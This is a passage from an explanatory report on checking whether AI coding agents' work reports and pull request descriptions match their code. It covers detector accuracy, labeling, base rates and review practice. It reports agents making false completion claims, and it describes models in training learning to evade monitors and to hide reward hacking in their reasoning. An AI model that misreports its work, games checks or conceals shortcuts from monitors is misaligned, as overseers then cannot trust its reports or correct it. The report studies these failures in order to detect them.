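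In one case that only FaithDetector caught, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more items load as the user scrolls down. The code loaded more items only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. When given the plain question, the model found no clear unfaithful claims in that summary. The error is easy to miss because the button did load more items.

In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's statement that the command `npm install` had created the file `package-lock.json`, because nobody had checked afterwards that the file was there. The researchers had accepted the claim because the record showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command succeeded, and the command normally creates this file. A supervisor could check by looking in the folder, but many such alarms would be a nuisance.

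It isn't clear which part of FaithDetector made the difference. A model asked an open question may list only the most obvious problems, and every claim it doesn't mention then counts as passed. Asking the same model to judge every claim, without the list of error types, would have been a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not isolate the effect of the error types.

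The scores may also be higher than the detector would get in everyday use. The researchers left out claims that they could not settle from the record, but a working checker would have to deal with them. They also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, in which case some of its mistakes would count as correct. All the reports came from SWE-chat, so the results may not hold for companies' private projects.

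### When the checker resembles the author

A supervisor who uses one model to check another has to decide how similar the two should be. A checker from the same family as the model it checks can probably handle the same programming languages and tools, and should be about as good at following the work. But if something in the first model's training caused it to misinterpret a request, a similar checker may make the same mistake.

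None of these studies tested this directly for written descriptions. Most of the agents' responses in SWE-chat came from Claude models, and FaithDetector uses a GPT model, but the researchers did not try a Claude model as the checker. For HalluJudge, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 wrote the comments, and Gemini 3 was better at judging them than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 may have been too lenient toward comments by GPT-5, a related model, or Gemini 3 may simply have been the better judge. The researchers do not give separate results for each model's comments, which would help distinguish these explanations.

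The closest evidence comes from the experiments on model-written tests described earlier, in which starting a new conversation helped more clearly than using a different model. This suggests that the checker should not see the author's conversation, but it doesn't show that a different model is better.

Asking one model the same question in several ways adds little. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues averaged the scores from HalluJudge's four prompts, the F1 score for Gemini 3 was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the best prompt alone. They conclude that the prompts do not complement one another. A model that misinterprets a diff with one prompt probably does so with the others too.

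Using models from different developers may help less than expected. The six models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from six developers. If their errors had been independent, all six would have missed only about 19 of the same false messages, but they all missed 1,272. Allowing for some types of error being harder to detect than others raises the expected number only to about 60. Part of the remaining overlap must come from messages like the one in Apache Doris, which no model could have judged from the diff. Models that learned from similar text may also miss the same errors, and the published results can't separate the two causes. In either case, a supervisor who gets the same "consistent" verdict from several models has much less assurance than the same number of independent checks would give.

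A checker can also give too much weight to how a report is written. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges relied on signs of completion such as confident closing language. They also cite an experiment in which a model judge preferred a fixed persuasive text, unrelated to the task, in less than 1% of comparisons, but more often preferred text structured to exploit the judge. Ordinary boasting may therefore be less dangerous than wording that training has shaped to satisfy a similar judge. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained on a detector's verdicts may learn to evade the detector.

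Researchers could measure the effect of similarity between writer and checker by having two families of models write reports on the same tasks, then having each family check both sets. If each family missed more errors in its own reports than the other family did, after adjusting for overall skill, that would be evidence that models tend to miss the errors similar models make. For now, measured differences in skill are a better basis for choosing a checker. On the same commit messages, the best model caught 85% of the false ones and the worst caught 22%.

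## Testing a checker and acting on its alarms

A published detection rate applies to one checker tested on one collection of descriptions. A team that wants to know how a checker will perform on reports from the team's own agents has to test it on those reports, using labels from people who have read the records of the agents' work.

### Building a test set

The test should start from a random sample of the descriptions the checker will be used on. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took at most one report from each, so that a few long sessions could not dominate the sample. They excluded sessions they had used while developing their detector and withheld everything that happened after the report.

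When mismatches are rare, a random sample contains too few to measure a checker's recall precisely. At the 1.7% rate that Gong and colleagues found, a sample of 1,000 pull request descriptions would include about 17 mismatches. A checker that caught 14 of them would have a measured recall of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 94%.

Labeling every alarm but only a sample of the other descriptions saves work. Suppose a checker flags 120 of the 1,000 descriptions, and 14 of those alarms are right. People then read a random quarter of the other 880 and find one mismatch, which suggests about four among the 880 and a recall of 14 out of 18, or 78%. If they had found two, the estimate would be 64%, and if they had found none, 100%. Precision therefore takes much less labeling to measure than recall.

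Two people should label each case without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement can be misleading when mismatches are rare, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 5 of 100 descriptions as mismatched, with 3 in common. They agree on 96 of the 100, but two people who each picked five at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58. For the 600 pull requests that Gong and colleagues labeled as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, kappa was 0.892. It averaged 0.757 when two of Yang and colleagues' researchers sorted false claims into eleven subtypes. For the sample of 435 reports, one researcher labeled the claims and another verified them, which is quicker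 but makes it easier for the second person to go along with the first.

The labelers also need a third answer, "cannot tell". Yang and colleagues called a claim faithful only if the record supported its full scope, and unfaithful only if the record contradicted it or the claim clearly went further than the evidence. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They left claims unresolved when the evidence could not settle them. Without this option, labelers have to guess, and their guesses affect the checker's score. When Peralta and colleagues looked for the reasons 353 pull requests were rejected, they labeled 117 of them "unknown".

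Researchers normally leave unresolved cases out of the scores, but a team should still count the alarms raised on them, because somebody will have to investigate those alarms too.

The data should then be split by project, so that no project is used both to develop the checker and to test it. Otherwise a trained model can score well by recognizing a project's habits. A checker that consists only of a prompt needs the same precaution, since its author may have adjusted the wording until it worked on certain examples. Thresholds should also be chosen using only the development projects. Gong and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.61 for their similarity score using the same labeled pull requests on which they measured its precision and recall. The best cutoff changed little when they repeated the choice on different parts of the data, but the published rates may still be slightly too high.

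It also helps to check who wrote each description. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human-written sample because bots or AI agents had created them. That left 5,574, so almost one in six had been mislabeled as human-written. With that many mislabeled, a comparison of error rates between people and agents would be unreliable.

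Claims from the same report are not independent, because an agent that misunderstood its task may make several false claims for that one reason. Yang and colleagues therefore resampled whole reports when they estimated the uncertainty in their results. FaithDetector's average F1 score over faithful and unfaithful claims was 12.64 percentage points higher than that of the plain question, with a 95% interval from 9.71 to 15.49.

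### Why planted falsehoods can mislead

Planting false statements in accurate descriptions solves the shortage of mismatches between descriptions and code. The labels are also reliable, because the tester knows what was changed. But planted falsehoods can differ from naturally occurring ones in ways that make a checker look better or worse than it is.

Selection is one of these ways. In CodeFuse-CommitEval, the test of commit messages described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the false messages and then filtered them by comparing them with its own description of each diff. The counts that Zhang and colleagues give for each stage show how much this removed:

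| What was falsified | Written | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 12,560 | 6,856 | 55% |
| Component | 11,717 | 5,242 | 45% |
| Missing change | 461 | 176 | 38% |
| Purpose | 8,061 | 2,983 | 37% |
| Function name | 1,103 | 381 | 35% |
| File name | 668 | 189 | 28% |
| Extra change | 15,379 | 4,140 | 27% |
| All | 49,949 | 19,967 | 40% |

Some of the discarded messages were still true, and discarding them was right. Others were probably discarded because Claude could not reconstruct the original message from the diff. But some may have been false in a way that Claude overlooked, such as a small invented change at the end of a long message. Another language model is likely to fail on these too, so removing them makes the test easier. The researchers checked the remaining false messages by hand and found that the labels were accurate, but this did not show whether the cases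 were typical.

The mix of errors also depends on who plants them. Omissions make up less than 1% of the false messages in this test, but they accounted for 22.0% of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues classified in agents' pull requests. A checker that catches 90% of wrong operations and 40% of omissions would have a recall of almost 90% on a test with 1% omissions and 79% on one with 22%.

Planted falsehoods can also leave traces in the wording. People wrote the accurate messages in CodeFuse-CommitEval and Claude wrote the false ones, so a model trained on such data could learn to tell the two authors apart without using the code. A simple test is to run the checker on the messages without the diffs. If it still does better than guessing, it is relying on something other than a mismatch between message and code.

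In a natural mismatch, whatever led the author to get the description wrong, such as a misleading function name or a test that seemed to cover more than it did, may also mislead the checker. Planted errors usually have no such cause, and it is hard to imitate.

A team should use natural mismatches to calculate the main rates it reports. Planted mismatches are still useful for testing errors that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as a commit message that hides a new external dependency. A checker that misses many obvious planted errors is not worth testing further, but one that catches them may still fail on natural ones.

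Yang and colleagues propose a related test that needs no invented work. An evaluator writes three reports on the same record, one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one that hedges too much. For the agent that wrongly listed a button among seven places with a new tooltip, the accurate report lists the places that have the tooltip and mentions the missing one. The overcautious report withdraws the whole claim, which avoids a false statement but hides real progress. A checker that only looks for falsehoods would rate it the same as the accurate report.

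### How many alarms will be right

Once a team knows a checker's recall and specificity, it can calculate the precision for any base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The table uses gpt-oss-20B as an example to show what would happen with 1,000 descriptions. The model's printed recall of 89.14% and specificity of 79.92% appear to be swapped, as explained earlier, so the table covers both readings. It uses base rates of 1.7%, the share of pull requests that were seriously inconsistent, and 37%, the share of work reports with at least one unfaithful claim.

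| Mismatched | Rates | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 1,000 | Corrected | 14 | 107 | 11% |
| 17 of 1,000 | As printed | 15 | 197 | 7% |
| 370 of 1,000 | Corrected | 296 | 68 | 81% |
| 370 of 1,000 | As printed | 330 | 127 | 72% |

The calculation assumes that the model would do as well on pull requests and work reports as it did on short commit messages, which nobody has shown. But the base rate would affect any checker the same way. At a base rate of 1.7%, about eight out of nine alarms are false even with the corrected rates. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, finding one real mismatch takes about 44 minutes, compared with six minutes at a base rate of 37%.

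When mismatches are rare, a few points of specificity matter more in choosing a checker than the same number of points of recall. At the low base rate, a checker with the printed figures would catch one or two more mismatches than a checker with the figures from the other reading, but it would also raise 90 more false alarms.

The base rate also affects how much a supervisor can infer when the model raises no alarm. With the corrected rates, about 0.4% of the descriptions the model doesn't flag would be mismatched at the low base rate, but 12% at the high one.

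FaithDetector has a recall of 87% and a much higher specificity, 97.8%. Its precision also depends on how often agents make false claims:

| False claims | Caught, per 1,000 claims | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 5 | 174 | 18 | 91% |
| One in 10 | 87 | 20 | 81% |
| One in 20 | 43 | 21 | 67% |
| One in 50 | 17 | 22 | 44% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from top to bottom, while the number of catches falls by a factor of ten. If an agent's next version makes far fewer false claims, alarms from the same checker will therefore be less trustworthy. Supervisors may be tempted to turn it off when they have also become less inclined to read the reports themselves.

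These rates are for single claims, but people receive whole reports. The reports Yang and colleagues scored had about six claims each. If errors are independent, FaithDetector would raise at least one false alarm on 13% of entirely faithful reports with six claims and on 36% of those with twenty, so longer reports would be flagged wrongly more often even if they were just as accurate.

### How many false alarms developers tolerate

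The best evidence on how many false alarms developers will tolerate comes from static analysis tools, which examine code for likely bugs without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) says that a check shown during code review must produce less than 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which the developer takes no positive action. A check that stops the code from compiling must produce none. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, surveyed developers at Microsoft and recommended that false alarms make up no more than 15% to 20% of a tool's warnings.

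Google's definition of a false positive also includes correct warnings that nobody considers worth fixing. Similarly, most developers in the survey by Wang and colleagues said that people ignore warnings about comments because they consider them non-critical. People can therefore start ignoring a checker of descriptions if it keeps reporting harmless inaccuracies, even when its reports are correct.

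A limit of 10% is hard to meet when mismatches are rare. At a base rate of 1.7% and a recall of 80%, a checker could raise only about 1.5 false alarms per 1,000 descriptions, which requires a specificity of 99.8% or more. None of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested came close to that specificity, and even FaithDetector would meet the limit only where about one claim in five is false. Exact checks, such as whether a named file is in the diff, could plausibly meet it.

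Developers formed these habits with tools that warn about possible bugs. They might be more patient with a checker of agents' reports, especially if its evidence takes less time to read than the report, but nobody seems to have measured this. For now, a team could let exact checks block a merge and show the language model's alarms as advice, with the quoted claim next to the relevant part of the record.

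### Deciding what an alarm means

An alarm signals that the description and the code change disagree. The person who receives it has to find out which is wrong, usually by comparing both with the original request. If the code does what was requested, the description needs correcting. If the description matches the request but the code does not, the work is unfinished. If the code does something that nobody asked for and the description omits it, the safest response is to reject the change until somebody explains it.

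Suppose an agent's pull request for the online shop is titled "Return each buyer only once and add a test for repeat orders", but the diff contains no test. The quickest way to silence the checker's alarm is to delete "and add a test for repeat orders" from the title, which would make the description true but leave the shop without the test. An agent told only to resolve the alarm might do this, so whoever writes the instruction should specify whether to change the text or the code.

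Some alarms show only that evidence is missing. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent reported "All clean" based on a line that showed only that a check had run. The right response was to run the check again and read all its output. A later run found a formatting error.

A correction also has to reach every place the false claim has spread to. The agent that reported 14 pending to-do items instead of ten had also written the number into a status file. After the user questioned the number, the agent recounted, corrected the file and delivered the change in a pull request, and the user downloaded the updated version. If the agent had corrected only its reply, the next agent to read the file would have started from the wrong number.

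Yang and colleagues suggest that a correction should name the claim it revises, keep what the record supports, and state what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. Users' complaints often contain the last item. One user told the agent exactly what to test next by reporting that the software was "broken still" after a fresh build and a new checkpoint (a saved state of the session).

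When there are more alarms than anyone can investigate, their order should depend on what would happen if someone relied on a false claim. Suppose an alarm about the claim "customer emails no longer appear in the logs" has a 20% chance of being right, and a leak would create 40 hours of work. Another alarm, about the claim "updated all 15 comments", has a 90% chance of being right, but relying on that claim if it were false would waste only ten minutes. The expected loss is eight hours for the first alarm and nine minutes for the second, so the first should take priority even though it is less likely to be right. These estimates will be rough, but the harm from false claims varies so much that rough estimates are often good enough.

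Yang and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating on claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. One agent in their sample gave a wrong count of files, but its comparison of two directories was still usable. A false claim that a fix was already in a merged pull request was more serious, because anyone who believed it could have released the software without the fix.

Each investigated alarm also provides a new label, so a team that records whether its alarms were right can track precision without extra labeling and notice when it falls. These records don't cover mismatches that the checker missed, so the team also has to read a random sample of the descriptions the checker let through.

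### How people review agents' pull requests

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, and public review records suggest that few people would see one. Duma and colleagues found recorded reviews for 38.6% of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. AI agents were the only reviewers for more than half of the reviewed pull requests. A person visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of all the pull requests.

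The low rate of human review may not be due to AI agents having written the code. In projects for which AIDev also has human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. Both totals include pull requests that received no review. In all the other projects, the rate for agents' pull requests was only about 10%, calculated from the published counts. A project's habits seem to matter more than who wrote the code, though the researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

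The content of human comments does depend on whether an agent or a person wrote the pull request. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Ordinary review comments made up 66% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 94% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues count remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as ordinary review, so these shares overstate how much criticism the pull requests received.

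Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests by agents in projects with at least 500 stars. In 79.1% of them, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7%, a reviewer added commits. The rest were unclear. The feedback and added commits mostly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automatic checks and project conventions, and less often with what the code did.

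Reviewers had intervened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by Copilot but in only one of 167 by Codex. Codex may have needed less correction, or its users may have inspected the work before opening the pull request. Neither study could detect reviews that left no trace on GitHub.

An alarm posted as an ordinary pull request comment may be read only by another AI agent, or by nobody. Where most changes merge without discussion, a serious alarm has to stop the merge or go to a named person. Yang and colleagues also advise making such checks routine, since the admitted errors they studied were discovered only when a user happened to challenge the report.

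### Using alarms to train the agent

A company that trains coding agents could lower an agent's reward whenever a checker flags its report. The agent might then learn to report honestly, or it might learn wording that the checker lets through, and the number of alarms would fall in both cases.

Suppose an agent makes 200 false claims, and a checker catches 174 and misses 26. After the agent is trained, the checker raises only 17 alarms. If the agent has stopped making the other 157 false claims, 26 remain undetected. If it has instead learned to phrase those 157 so that they pass, 183 are undetected, and the checker's recall has fallen from 87% to 9%. The checker cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

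Zvi Mowshowitz makes the general argument against such training in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He says developers should train a model only on its final output and never on the methods they use to detect misbehavior, because training on those methods teaches the model to defeat them. The essay discusses OpenAI's finding that, under enough pressure from training, models learned to hide their intentions in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's paper, *CoT Monitoring*, also explains why developers want automatic monitors. As the company scaled up reinforcement learning, its agents found more complex ways to cheat that were harder to detect, and manual monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

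Google published a more recent example in October 2026. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) also affected the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe this as an accident and an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

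According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

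The 61% fall is in vocabulary and overstates the drop in disclosures. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty would have discouraged open discussion without reducing the number of shortcuts.

As in Google's run, an agent trained on a report checker can reduce the penalty by changing its words, which is usually easier than changing its work. But Google's training discouraged candor, because a model that openly described a shortcut was more likely to be penalized than one that took it silently. A good report checker penalizes false claims, so an agent that admits it read six of ten files is not penalized for the admission. The checker can also compare the report with the diff and the log, which the agent cannot change by rewording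 the report.

These advantages are easy to lose. If the same reward also depends on finishing the task, and the grader detects unfinished work from the report, an honest admission lowers the agent's reward, as it did in Google's run. If the checker looks only for false statements, an agent can satisfy it by not mentioning the unfinished work. If the checker treats the agent's written reasoning as evidence, training could make that reasoning less informative too.

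There is still a good case for training agents to report honestly. Rewards for apparent success may already encourage false claims, and without honesty training that pressure would remain. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting when it could not complete a task, and reported that it made deceptive claims less often than the earlier model o3. This suggests that such training can help, though the two models also differed in other ways. Mowshowitz's rule does not clearly forbid such training, since a work report is part of the agent's output. The objection applies to using the same checker for both training and monitoring.

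Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task, so that an agent is not penalized for honestly reporting a failure. The feedback would identify the false claim and the record that contradicts it, and would also penalize reports that hedge too much or omit real progress. Nobody has tested whether the proposal makes reports more faithful without reducing how much work agents complete.

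A company that tries this should train mainly on exact checks, which an agent cannot pass by changing only its wording, and keep at least one other checker out of training. The second checker may miss the same false claims as the first, as the six models' overlapping errors on commit messages suggest. So people still have to label a new random sample of reports after training, including reports that no checker flagged. In the example above, such a sample would show whether 26 or 183 false claims went undetected.
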